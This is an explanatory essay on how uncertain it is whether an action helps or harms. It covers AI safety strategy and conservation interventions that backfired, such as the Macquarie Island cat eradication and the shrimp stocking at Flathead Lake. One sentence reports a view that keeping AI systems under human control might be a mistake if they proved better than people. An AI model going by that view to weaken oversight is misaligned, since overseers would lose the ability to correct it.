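# Sign uncertainty in AI safety strategy and the lessons of conservation interventions that backfired

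## What does it mean for an action's sign to be uncertain?

An action has an uncertain sign when the evidence does not settle whether it does more good than harm. The term comes from arithmetic, where a number's sign is plus or minus. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom framed the question as whether we want more of a thing or less. Conservationists have faced that question for decades, because some of their interventions harmed the animals and plants they were meant to protect. People who work to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask it about their own efforts.

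AI safety strategy is the choice among research, policy, advocacy and company decisions meant to reduce the risks from AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, divides the task in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) into safety progress (learning to develop more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a given step would be) and capability restraint (slowing or steering development when safety requires it). Much technical research contributes to safety progress, while regulation of AI companies or a treaty between rival governments may be a form of restraint. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, covers the policy tools available to different actors and how advocates may influence their use. For companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025)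 describes a voluntary framework under which a developer would pause development or deployment if its safeguards could not manage the risks it had found. The sign of each of these options is open to doubt. Carlsmith favours building the capacity for restraint, but in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he calls the sign of some kinds of restraint "quite unobvious" once one also counts the danger of concentrated power.

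### Net effect, baseline and backfire

An action's net effect is the total of its good and bad consequences, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative is usually inaction, and what would have happened in that case is the baseline. Suppose a reserve holds 1,000 birds, and after ten years of a manager's work it holds 800. If the population would have fallen to 500 without the work, the net effect on the birds was +300. If it would have fallen only to 900, the same count of 800 means a net effect of −100, and the work backfired. An action backfires when it leaves the thing it was meant to help worse off than it would have been without the action. Backfiring is narrower than having a bad net effect, since an action can help its target and do greater harm elsewhere.

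Sign uncertainty often accompanies deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on a model of the system or on the probabilities of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Either condition can occur without the other. A bet on a fair coin has an uncertain sign even though everybody agrees on the model and the odds. Experts may also disagree deeply about how much good a measure will do, even if it does some good in every model they propose. The hard cases combine the two conditions, and philosophers have tried to describe them with sets of probabilities instead of single ones, and with theories about outcomes that nobody has thought of yet.

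### Sign and size

Uncertainty about the size of an action's effect is usually easier to accept than uncertainty about its sign. If a measure will save between 10 and 1,000 birds, a manager may overpay for it but will not kill birds by adopting it. If the range is −500 to 1,000, adopting the measure could kill up to 500 birds.

Statisticians distinguish errors about an effect's direction from errors about its size. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a confident estimate in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign, and an overstatement of size a Type M error, for magnitude. Their example is a survey of 2,972 Americans in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant by the usual test. But earlier research on births had found differences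 of around one point or less for most factors, and the survey's standard error, the typical distance of such an estimate from the truth, was 3.3 points. Gelman and Carlin asked what a survey of that size would find if the true difference were 0.1 points. It would have a 2.7% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 2.3% chance of one in the wrong direction. So a significant result would have the wrong sign 46% of the time, and on average would overstate the effect by a factor of 77. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the effect by a factor of 8 on average.

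With good data, sign errors are rare and exaggeration is small. In a study with an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, a statistically significant result has the wrong sign about once in a million times and overstates the size by about 12%. As data get worse, exaggeration becomes a problem once the chance of detection drops below 50%, while sign errors become common only below about 10%. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes the usefulness of these measures for designing and interpreting studies, and recommends testing against a minimum effect worth caring about. This objection concerns statistical procedure and doesn't undermine the distinction between direction and size. Most decisions in AI strategy lack even noisy survey data, so people must estimate the sign from arguments.

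### Near-even odds

Take an action with a 51% chance of +100 units of good and a 49% chance of −100. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = +2.

Now move two percentage points of probability from the good outcome to the bad one:

0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2.

The stakes are as large as before, but the advice has reversed. With a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100, the expected value would be +20, and the chance of a gain would have to fall by more than ten points to make it negative. When the odds are nearly even, errors about the size of the gain or loss can also reverse the sign. At 51/49, a loss of 105 instead of 100 brings the expected value to −0.45.

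A 51% chance of doing good is no obstacle to action if the figure is exact, and casinos profit from margins not much wider. It is a problem if the figure is a guess that could as easily have been 49%. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, for example, puts the probability that AI safety work has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, but with very low "resilience", meaning that modest new evidence could change the estimate a lot.

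Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks the odds are even closer to 50/50. In an October 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether someone with a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or only 51%. Karnofsky tended to think it was worse than 51/49. He said the figure gets closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive amount, as people learn about more of the considerations they should have had in mind.

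The arithmetic above suggests how this could happen. People who choose a project usually start with the reasons in its favour, since those drew them to it. Suppose they start at 70/30, for an expected value of +40. Then they notice that the project may draw effort away from a better approach, or give its users false confidence, and each discovery takes a few points off the 70. By the time they reach 51/49, nearly all the expected value is gone, and losing two more points would make it negative.

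This cannot be a general law of learning. Someone with unbiased estimates has no reason to expect new information to lower them on average, because any such reason should already have led them to lower the estimates. Karnofsky's remark is better read as a claim about people's initial estimates, and he does say that people will always be prone to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. The figure is one experienced person's judgment and isn't based on a count of cases.

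Bostrom's talk offers some support from a different direction. He describes "deliberation ladders", chains of arguments in which each step overturns the last. Funding nanotechnology seems good because of its medical and industrial uses, then bad because it could yield new weapons, then good again because otherwise irresponsible people will develop it first. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare. Funding looks good once more if serious preparation begins only when a large project is under way, because an early start then lengthens that time. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the arguments end where the thinker happens to stop, so somebody who has changed their mind five times should not put great trust in the sixth answer.

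Near-even odds of helping or harming may describe only the cases in which the work matters at all. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which Luc Brinkman co-wrote, paraphrases Karnofsky as seeing a 49% chance that his actions make things worse. Wiblin, however, thought it far more likely that most safety work will make no difference in the end. If a project has a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 5.1% chance of +100 and a 4.9% chance of −100, the odds are still 51/49 in the cases where it changes something, but the overall chance of doing harm is about one in twenty.

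The other qualification is that noise falls as the number of projects grows. Wiblin objected that doubling all the safety work in the world would surely be better than a 51/49 bet, and Karnofsky agreed for this reason. If 10,000 projects of equal size each had an independent 51% chance of doing good, the chance that their total was positive would be about 98%. This calculation assumes that the projects are independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken premise, they fail together, and adding more of them makes the loss larger.

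### Compared with what, by when, and for whom

The sign of an action can depend on the baseline it is compared with, even when everyone agrees on what happened. In *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) modelled biodiversity offset schemes, which require developers who destroy habitat to create or protect habitat elsewhere. They simulated the same scheme over 100 years in regions where biodiversity would have fallen, held steady or risen without new development, and compared the outcome with different baselines.

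| Trend without development or offsets | Against the level at the start | Against no development | Against development without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Loss | Gain | Gain |
| Stable | No change | No change | Gain |
| Rising | Gain | Loss | Gain |

Bull and colleagues use "baseline" for the starting level and "counterfactual" for each of the two alternatives. The baseline is a poor guide to the scheme's effect because ecosystems change on their own. Choosing between the counterfactuals requires judging whether the developers would have built anyway.

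Whether an action in AI strategy helps or harms can also depend on what would have happened without it. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligent AI. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing then lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival would have rushed anyway, but raises it by forty if the rival would have held back. The numbers are invented, but disputes about whether to race are often about what the rival would do if your country held back.

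Sometimes an effect has the same sign whichever baseline is used. *A counterfactual approach to measure the impact of wet grassland conservation* compared bird numbers on British reserves between 1994 and 2018 with three estimates of what would have happened without conservation. The effect was positive for all four of the targeted wading species.

An action's sign can also depend on when it is assessed. When Bull and colleagues simulated offsets for already deteriorating grassland around Melbourne, the scheme took about 30 years to do better than a ban on development, because restored grassland needs time to mature. Compared with a ban, the scheme would look worse in year 10 and better in year 50. The uncertainty grows over longer periods. Wiblin was willing to put some AI safety work at 60/40 if people judged it 20 to 50 years from now, but found 51/49 more realistic over a billion years.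 Karnofsky accepted that a smaller scope makes 60/40 more reasonable, and thought the difficulty extends well beyond AI. In his view, even handing out bed nets against malaria comes very close to 50/50 if one counts the effects on all future generations.

An action's sign also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that if insects can suffer, a policy's effects on insects might outweigh its effects on people because insects are so numerous. Karnofsky raises a related doubt about whose values should shape the future, since techniques that keep AI systems under human control could be a mistake if the systems turned out to be better than people, or better at reasoning about what is worth wanting. More data would not settle these disagreements, because two people can accept the same forecast in every detail and still assign the action opposite signs.

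### Bad decisions and bad results

A backfire does not prove that the decision was a bad one. If a measure has a 90% chance of saving a species and a 10% chance of hastening its loss, and no better option exists, a manager who tries it and fails has been unlucky. People find this hard to keep in mind. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people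 and found a larger effect, which appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may be a clue to what the decision maker knew, when nobody else can check. People can also learn about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, much as a player can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it, although the player learns very little from one draw.

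Conservation is a useful comparison for AI strategy in large part because its managers have intervened many times, in many places, and recorded many of the results, including bad ones. They act on systems they cannot fully model, in which species affect one another through many routes and conditions change during the work. People who work on AI safety have far less evidence to learn from. Brinkman's essay describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but does no good, or does harm, without its staff noticing. A conservation manager can often count the birds a few years later and try something else at the next site, while some decisions about AI may come only once. The conservation record also needs careful reading because, as Bull and colleagues complain, people often treat any recovery after an intervention as success and any further decline as failure,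 without asking what would have happened anyway.

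## Why can removing or adding one species have the opposite of the intended effect?

Species affect one another directly, by eating, sheltering or competing with each other, and indirectly, through other species. A manager who removes a predator to help its prey is counting on a direct effect, but the predator probably eats other animals too, and these may multiply once it is gone. If they compete with the species the manager wanted to help, or ruin its habitat, they can do it more harm than the predator did. Adding a species carries a similar risk, because it changes the numbers of the animals it eats, and those animals eat other species or are eaten by them.

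Most interventions of this kind are press perturbations, which are sustained changes to one part of an ecosystem, such as a yearly cull, an eradication or the arrival of a species that stays. *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics* contrasts them with pulse perturbations, which are short and acute. Ecologists ask whether an ecosystem returns to its earlier state after a pulse. Because a press continues, they ask instead which species end up more or less numerous than before.

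### A predator, seabirds and rabbits

Suppose a predator on an island eats seabirds and rabbits, and the rabbits graze away the plants that hide the birds' nests, roughly as on Macquarie Island in the Southern Ocean, where the predators were cats. A manager removes the predator. Call the direct benefit to the birds 1 unit. The removal also raises the number of rabbits by r, and each extra unit of rabbits costs the birds h. The net effect on the birds is

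1 − r × h.

If r and h are both 1/2, the birds gain 0.75. If both are 2, the birds lose 3.

Suppose the manager knows only that r and h each lie between 1/3 and 3. The harm then lies between 1/9 and 9, and the net effect between +8/9 and −8, so the intervention could help or backfire. To calculate the probability of a backfire, the manager must also assume how likely the different values are. A common choice is a log-uniform distribution, which treats equal ratios as equally likely, so r is as likely to fall between 1/3 and 1 as between 1 and 3. If r and h are also independent, each pair of values (r, h) is as likely as the pair (1/r, 1/h), whose product lies on the other side of 1. The chance of a backfire is therefore one half.

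The odds are even, but the expected net effect is about −0.47 because the birds can gain at most 8/9 of a unit and can lose 8.

More knowledge may or may not help the manager decide. If a survey of nests shows that h is at most 1/3, even the largest possible r gives a harm of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which at worst cancels the benefit, so the manager can rule out a backfire without measuring r. If the survey shows that h is exactly 1, the harm equals r, which is as likely to be above 1 as below it. The odds of a backfire are then the same as before the survey, even though this measurement is more precise than the upper bound in the first case. The value of information, which is the gain in expected outcome from learning something before deciding, is based on comparisons like this one.

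### The community matrix

Real food webs contain far more than two routes from one species to another, and ecologists keep track of them with a table called the community matrix, A. The entry in row i and column j is the change in species i's growth rate when species j becomes slightly more abundant. For the island it could look like this:

| Effect on the growth of | Of more birds | Of more rabbits | Of more predators |
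|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | −1 | −h | −1 |
| Rabbits | 0 | −1 | −r |
| Predators | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The −1s on the diagonal mean that each species limits its own growth, for instance by running short of space. The matrix contains only direct effects. The long-run response to a press has to include the indirect ones, and Koslicki and Novak (2017), in *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, set out how to obtain it. Let N stand for the list of all the species' abundances, f(N) for their growth rates, and u for the constant rates at which people add or remove each species. At equilibrium nothing grows or shrinks, so

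f(N) + u = 0.

If people change u by a small amount Δu and keep it there, abundances shift by some ΔN until growth is zero again. For small changes, growth changes by A × ΔN, so the new equilibrium requires

A × ΔN + Δu = 0, and therefore ΔN = −A⁻¹ × Δu.

The matrix −A⁻¹ is the inverse of −A. Its entry in row i and column j is the long-run change in species i per unit of sustained addition to species j, with all direct and indirect effects combined.

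If the predators on the island are held one unit lower, the rabbits increase by r, at which point their self-limitation offsets the missing predation. The birds gain 1 from the missing predators and lose h for each of the r extra rabbits, so their equilibrium changes by 1 − rh, as before. Including the food that the predators get from birds and rabbits would change the last row of the table and the size of the birds' response, but it would not change the sign of that response as long as the system is stable.

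The method describes only small changes near an equilibrium, and an eradication isn't a small change. It can also be very sensitive to errors, because inverting a matrix involves dividing by its determinant. When that number is close to zero, slight changes in conditions can move the equilibrium a long way, as Barabás, Pásztor and colleagues (2014) explain in *Sensitivity analysis of coexistence in ecological communities*.

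In Koslicki and Novak's four-species example, species 2 eats species 1, species 3 eats species 2, and species 4 eats both 2 and 3. When the benefit that species 4 gets from species 2 is set at 0.045, steadily adding individuals of species 1 makes species 1 decline in the long run by about 12 units for each unit added. When that benefit is lowered to 0.005, species 1 increases by about 0.7 units instead. The response of species 4 to additions of species 3, which it eats, also changes from a slight decline to an increase. If species 4 eats only species 3, forming a simple chain, no error in the interaction strengths can reverse the direction of any response. The extra feeding link creates the ambiguity because it adds a second route by which the same species affect each other.

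### Yodzis's food webs

In a 1988 paper that became the starting point for later work on the subject, the ecologist Peter Yodzis applied the inverse matrix to whole food webs. He assumed that ecologists knew which species eat which but had only a rough idea of how strongly the species interact. He drew interaction strengths at random from plausible ranges, inverted the matrix, and noted which species rose and which fell. He repeated this many times to see whether the results agreed.

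*Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (Attayde and Hansson, 2001) describes the long-term outcomes of press perturbations as highly indeterminate, both in the signs of the responses and in which species responded most. Raising a targeted species' death rate often failed to reduce its numbers, as Holmes and Kareiva (2000) recount, and the responses of its predators, prey and competitors varied widely. When later researchers misestimated interaction strengths by up to an order of magnitude, the share of signs they predicted correctly fell towards the 50% expected from chance.

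Yodzis's results also matter for deciding how long to wait before judging an intervention. Direct effects usually come first, since removing a predator spares birds in the same season, while indirect effects appear only after other populations have grown. In the island example with r × h = 2, the removal eventually reduces the bird population by one unit. If each population, left alone, covers about two thirds of the distance to a new equilibrium in four years, the birds increase for two years after the removal, return to their starting number after five, and then remain below it, so a manager who counted them in year 3 would wrongly conclude that the removal had worked.

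Yodzis suggested as a rule of thumb that a press experiment should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey species. Few seabird managers could wait that long before their first assessment, because seabirds can live for decades.

Attayde and Hansson tested the signs of these effects in an experiment. In August 1997 they hung eight plastic enclosures of about three cubic metres each in the water and put three small perch in each of four. They compared the growth of algae and of zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water, with and without fish. They counted an effect's sign as settled only if it had at least a 90% chance of being positive or at least a 90% chance of being negative. Most effects on individual groups were undetermined. But after 28 days the fish had a settled, and surprisingly positive, effect on the growth of zooplankton as a whole, even though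 they eat zooplankton.

The direction of an effect was easier to establish for broad groups than for single genera, and easier after 28 days than after 14. A manager concerned with total plankton therefore has an easier problem than one trying to save a particular species, which is often the aim of conservation. The experiment was still far shorter than the several months that Yodzis's rule would have required, so some effects might have changed direction later.

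### Seals and hake

In 1998 Yodzis used the same random sampling of unknown strengths to study a dispute over culling fur seals off the west coast of southern Africa. The seals eat hake, a valuable fish, so a cull could leave more hake for the fishing fleet. But seals also eat other fish, some of which compete with hake or prey on them, and large hake eat small hake. In the model, a cull was more likely to reduce than to increase the total catch of the commercially fished species.

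Yodzis (2001), in *Must top predators be culled for the sake of fisheries?*, points out that people who fish are top predators competing with other top predators for food. Removing a competitor doesn't necessarily increase the catch, because that competitor may also be suppressing a third one. *The interplay between fishery yield and top predator culling* examined culls in four theoretical food webs and found that the response of the catch could be positive, negative or both.

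Some fisheries scientists were less pessimistic about such models. In *A brief introduction to some approaches to multispecies/ecosystem modelling*, Butterworth and Plagányi (2004) expected reliable predictions to come sooner for top predators than for other species, because modellers need to represent fewer links. This may help predict how fishing affects seals. To assess the proposed cull, however, modellers must predict how having fewer seals would affect fish lower in the food web, which could happen through many more routes.

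### Predictions from signs alone

Interaction strengths are slow to measure, so in 1974 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed loop analysis, which uses only whether each direct effect is positive, negative or absent. The analyst traces every route from the species under pressure to the species of interest. For each route, the analyst multiplies the signs along it by the signs of the feedbacks among the species not on the route. If all the products have the same sign, the sign of the response is certain whatever the interaction strengths. If they differ, the analyst can still state what the sign depends on. On the island, the birds gain if r × h is less than 1.

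In a large food web such conditions may contain hundreds of terms. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2002), in *Relevance of community structure in assessing indeterminacy of ecological predictions*, rewrote Levins's procedure as matrix algebra, and in a companion paper, *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems* (2003), they tested a score for how determinate each prediction is. They call the products described above feedback cycles, and the score is

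|positive cycles − negative cycles| ÷ all cycles.

A score of 1 means every cycle pushes in the same direction, and 0 means they are evenly split. In a plankton model with five variables, adding to variable 1 affects that same variable through six positive cycles and one negative one, so the score is (6 − 1)/7, or 0.71. Of the 25 responses in that model, eight scored 1 and five scored 0. The seabirds on the island would score 0, because the removal helps them by one route and harms them by another.

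Dambacher and colleagues then checked the scores against simulations of 18 model ecosystems, in which they varied the interaction strengths at random over two orders of magnitude. They concluded that, in general, one can have some confidence in a predicted sign if its score is above 0.5. However, the score counts strong and weak routes equally, so it can mislead when one link dominates. Koslicki and Novak add that the scores shrink quickly towards zero as food webs become more complex, which makes the method of little use for large ones. Its main advantages are that it needs no measurements and that an analyst can easily try different assumptions about which species affect each other.

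In some networks, the signs of the effects between species are enough to determine whether a sustained change in one species will raise or lower each of the others. Giordano and Altafini (2017) proved in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* that this holds whenever every loop linking two or more species contains an even number of negative effects, provided the system is stable and each species limits its own growth. Networks of plants and their pollinators meet the loop condition because all the effects between species in them are positive. Food webs do not, because a predator harms its prey and the prey benefits the predator, which makes a loop with one negative effect.

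For networks that fail this test, Giordano and Altafini offer another that uses rough bounds on each strength. It requires calculating the response only for the combinations in which each strength is at its lowest or highest value. On the island, the four combinations give the birds net effects of +8/9, 0, 0 and −8, so the effect could be positive, zero or negative. With h fixed at 1/3, only +8/9 and 0 remain.

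### How much measurement is enough?

A complete measurement would require a separate press experiment on each species, each time recording how every other species responds. Dambacher and colleagues found only two published cases in natural systems, one in an abandoned field and one on a university lawn. It therefore matters how useful partial or inaccurate measurements can be.

Early work suggested that the responses of most food webs would be hard to predict. *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) combined field data with simulated networks and found that prediction required very good estimates of interaction strength even in webs with only about 25 pairwise interactions. Poor estimates still did better on average than knowing only the signs of the interactions. In the same line of work, removing all error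 from the strongest half of the interactions hardly improved predictions if the other half remained poorly known.

Iles and Novak (2016) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*. Earlier studies had drawn interaction strengths from the same distribution for webs of every size. Iles and Novak derived them from body size, which governs how fast animals burn energy and how much they eat. They generated 5,000 food webs, introduced errors of up to tenfold into the strengths, and counted how many predicted signs stayed the same. Accuracy still declined as webs grew and errors increased, but more slowly, and it stayed above 50%. Webs with a larger share of the possible feeding links were easier to predict.

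Indirect effects explain this. Each is the product of the links along its route, so it is strong only if every link is strong. When body size sets the strengths, complex webs have a few strong links and many weak ones, and the effects along most long routes are almost zero. Direct effects then determine the sign of the net effect more often. In complex webs, accurately knowing just the strongest 5% of interactions improved predictions a good deal. Iles and Novak cite sea otters as a real example of such regularity, because the otters' effect on kelp has the same sign across a wide range of latitudes.

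How much this helps in the field is unclear. For large food webs with few of the possible links, accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and ecologists think large natural webs tend to be like this. Iles and Novak reply that field workers may have missed many weak links. They also concede that the animal that matters most may be one that doesn't fit the body-size rules, such as the sea otter, which has an unusually fast metabolism.

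When only some species can be measured well, *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) recommends starting with the death rates and feeding rates of long-lived top predators that eat many kinds of prey. The paper illustrates its method with Gatun Lake in Panama, where introducing peacock bass, a predatory fish, had changed the whole food web. The model used rough body-size rules instead of local measurements, and it predicted the right direction of change for nine of twelve groups of species.

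The model failed on black terns and two groups of fish. It predicted that the terns would benefit from the decline of competing predators, but in the lake they declined too, so the model would have been little help to a manager trying to protect them. Getting nine out of twelve right is much better than chance, but this was only one lake, and ecologists knew the outcome beforehand.

### Ensemble models and their critics

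Modern versions of Yodzis's approach are called ensemble ecosystem models. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) describes the usual procedure. Modellers decide which species interact, draw thousands of sets of interaction strengths and growth rates at random, and keep the sets under which all the species coexist and the system recovers from small disturbances. They then simulate the intervention in every model they kept and report the share of models in which each species increases. The method is appealing because it doesn't require a long record of population counts, which managers rarely have. *Revealing beliefs using ensemble ecosystem modelling to extrapolate expert beliefs* presents it as a way to turn experts' incomplete beliefs into predictions.

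Coexistence and stability are weak evidence, however. The seabird system is stable for every value of r and h, so the stability test would rule out no models and the ensemble would remain split. The reported share of models that show a backfire also depends on how modellers draw r and h. If they draw both log-uniformly between 1/3 and 3, half the models show a backfire. If they draw both uniformly over the same range, which makes values above 1 three times as likely as values below 1, the share is 82%. Modellers who know only the range have no strong reason to prefer either distribution.

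*Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (2024) criticises the two tests themselves, because both describe behaviour near an equilibrium, while real ecosystems may spend long periods in transition. Treating a transition as an equilibrium can lead modellers to choose different parameters and managers to make different decisions.

*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether good population data would solve the problem. The data came from 110 microcosms, laboratory containers in which three to five species of single-celled animals lived together under controlled conditions. Other researchers had counted every species daily for 19 days, and few managers will ever have records as complete. For each microcosm, the team found 500 sets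 of model parameters that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated a sustained reduction of one species at a time and checked whether the 500 models agreed on what would happen to the others.

They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the models gave the same sign. By that standard, predictions were ambiguous for 91% of the simulated perturbations. The models did agree that the species under pressure would decline, but a manager could have guessed that without them. The models clearly agreed on whether two species were competitors, partners, or predator and prey in fewer than 1% of cases. When the team fitted models to the first 18 days and forecast the last day, none of the 50 best-fitting models for any microcosm came within 25% of the true number for every species.

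The paper's title goes further than its experiment supports. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues measured whether models agreed with one another, but did not reduce a species in the microcosms to see which models were right. Their simulated interventions ran for only three days, and they used one standard family of equations. They argue, reasonably, that real ecosystems are harder in nearly every respect, with more species, worse data and a changing environment. But their counts came from populations that nobody was manipulating, so they contain little information about how species respond to intervention, and records of actual interventions contain more.

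## What happened when conservation interventions backfired?

In 1955 agricultural officials in Hawaii released a predatory snail to protect crops. Fishery managers in Montana began stocking a small shrimp in 1968 to feed salmon. By 2001 Tasmanian park managers had killed the last cats on Macquarie Island, and in 2012 a government programme moved Tasmanian devils to an island that had none. All four interventions did serious damage, and biologists have followed each closely enough to explain how. Only the shrimp stocking clearly backfired in the strict sense of harming the species it was meant to help. The other three did their worst harm to species that their planners were not trying to help.

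### Cats, rabbits and a virus on Macquarie Island

In the nineteenth century, sealers and other visitors brought cats, rabbits and rodents to Macquarie Island. A researcher estimated in 1977 that the cats were killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, and the cats had probably helped wipe out two kinds of land bird found nowhere else. The rabbits damaged the vegetation whenever their numbers peaked. From 1978 managers infected them almost every year with the *Myxoma* virus, which often kills rabbits, and the plants recovered for two decades. The 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase, and it set aside money for more virus. Managers therefore expected the seabirds to return while the virus kept the rabbits down.

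The seabirds did return. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues report in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years, and that blue petrels and fairy prions began to recolonise it from rocks offshore. The extra rabbits mainly harmed the plants, unlike in the worked example of seabirds and rabbits.

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, concluded from rabbit counts, vegetation surveys and satellite images that removing the cats had let the rabbits multiply even though the virus programme was still running. By 2007 some valleys and slopes were severely damaged, and the team estimated that nearly 40% of the island's area had changed, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. Tasmania has since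 listed four plant species as endangered. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that further conservation work would cost more than AU$24 million.

Dowding and colleagues, one of whom worked for Tasmania's parks service, objected that the virus programme had been failing at the same time. The supplier had no new stock from early 1999 to late 2000. It made its last batch in October 2000, due to expire in April 2002, and rangers used this over ever smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. The original analysis had treated the virus as either present or absent, so it could not account for this decline.

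Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had established themselves on an island that already had cats, and the rabbit population ranged from 50,000 to 150,000 between 1956 and 1978, when nobody was managing the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits. Dowding and colleagues replied that 2,000 surviving females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year.

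*Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, a reply by Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, reran the analysis using the number of rabbits that rangers had hit each year with virus-soaked air-gun pellets. Because the last batch of virus had expired in 2002, the reply assumed that the virus had almost no effect from 2003. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of population estimates and about 40,000 on another. The number of virus releases had a small effect on the first set and no statistically significant effect on the second. The reply also suggested that cats might have affected rabbit numbers more in 2000 than in the nineteenth century because the early cats had plenty of seabirds to eat, but by 1997 seabirds were so scarce that the cats lived mainly on rabbits. If so, the cats were probably killing far fewer than 60,000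 seabirds a year by the time managers removed them.

The reply makes it likely that removing the cats contributed to the damage, but its estimate of how much is fragile. The data run from 1991 to 2006 and include only about two years when the cats were gone and the virus was still within its expiry date. In the other years without cats, both controls were missing or nearly so. If the assumed strength of the virus is wrong, the model's estimate for the cats will include some of the virus's effect, or the reverse. Production of the virus would have stopped anyway, so the cat eradication should be compared with an island that had cats and a failing virus programme, where rabbits might also have increased.

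The two teams also disagreed about the managers' foresight. Dowding and colleagues argued that the cats had to go first because nobody yet knew how to eradicate rabbits and rodents from so large an island. The parks service had planned since 1991 to deal with the other species once it could, and the work would have cost about the same with or without cats, so Dowding and colleagues did not count the AU$24 million as a cost of the cat eradication. Bergstrom and colleagues called the eradication "much-needed" but argued that managers who expected so many rabbits would have put far more effort into other controls as soon as they learned that virus production was ending.

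In 2011 the Tasmanian government and the Australian Antarctic Division removed the rabbits, rats and mice with poison bait, hunting and another release of virus. Fenced plots had already shown that the native plants recover quickly once grazing stops. But *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*, from the University of Tasmania's Institute for Marine and Antarctic Studies (IMAS), describes a side effect. Brown skuas, large predatory seabirds native to the island, had come to depend on rabbits during the breeding season. Some starved for lack of prey and others ate poisoned carcasses. The number of skua nests fell by almost half before recovering to 75% of its earlier level, and breeding success fell from about one chick per nest to less than one for every two nests. Managers had expected a decline but had not estimated its size.

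### The shrimp that ate the salmon's food

Opossum shrimp are crustaceans one to two centimetres long, native to a few deep, cold lakes. In 1949 managers put some into Kootenay Lake in British Columbia to feed rainbow trout. The lake's kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye salmon, benefited more than the trout and began to grow much faster. Managers then stocked the shrimp in more than 100 other lakes, mostly to help kokanee. Montana's Department of Fish, Wildlife and Parks put them into three lakes upstream of Flathead Lake between 1968 and 1975. The shrimp drifted downstream and appeared in Flathead Lake in 1981.

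Managers added the shrimp as food for kokanee salmon, but the kokanee could hardly eat them. Kokanee feed by day in the top 30 metres of water, while the shrimp spend the day near the bottom and rise only at night, as Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991) explain in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement*. At night the shrimp competed with the kokanee by eating the water fleas and other tiny animals that kokanee also depend on. The density of water fleas in Flathead Lake fell from 2.8 to 0.35 per litre.

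Kootenay Lake had been an exception because of its currents. Upwelling water carried the shrimp into a shallow bay, where they could not retreat to deep water by day and the kokanee could catch them. The managers who copied the experiment were following a real success, but it depended on currents that most other lakes lacked.

Kokanee from Flathead Lake spawned mainly in McDonald Creek, in Glacier National Park, where bald eagles gathered each autumn to eat them. Spencer and colleagues recorded what happened there and in the fishery:

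| Measure | Before the collapse | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak count of spawning kokanee in McDonald Creek | 26,000 to 118,000 (1979–1985) | 50 |
| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often more than 100,000 | None reported |
| Peak count of bald eagles | 639 (1981) | 25 |
| Visitors to the eagle viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Fewer than 1,000 |

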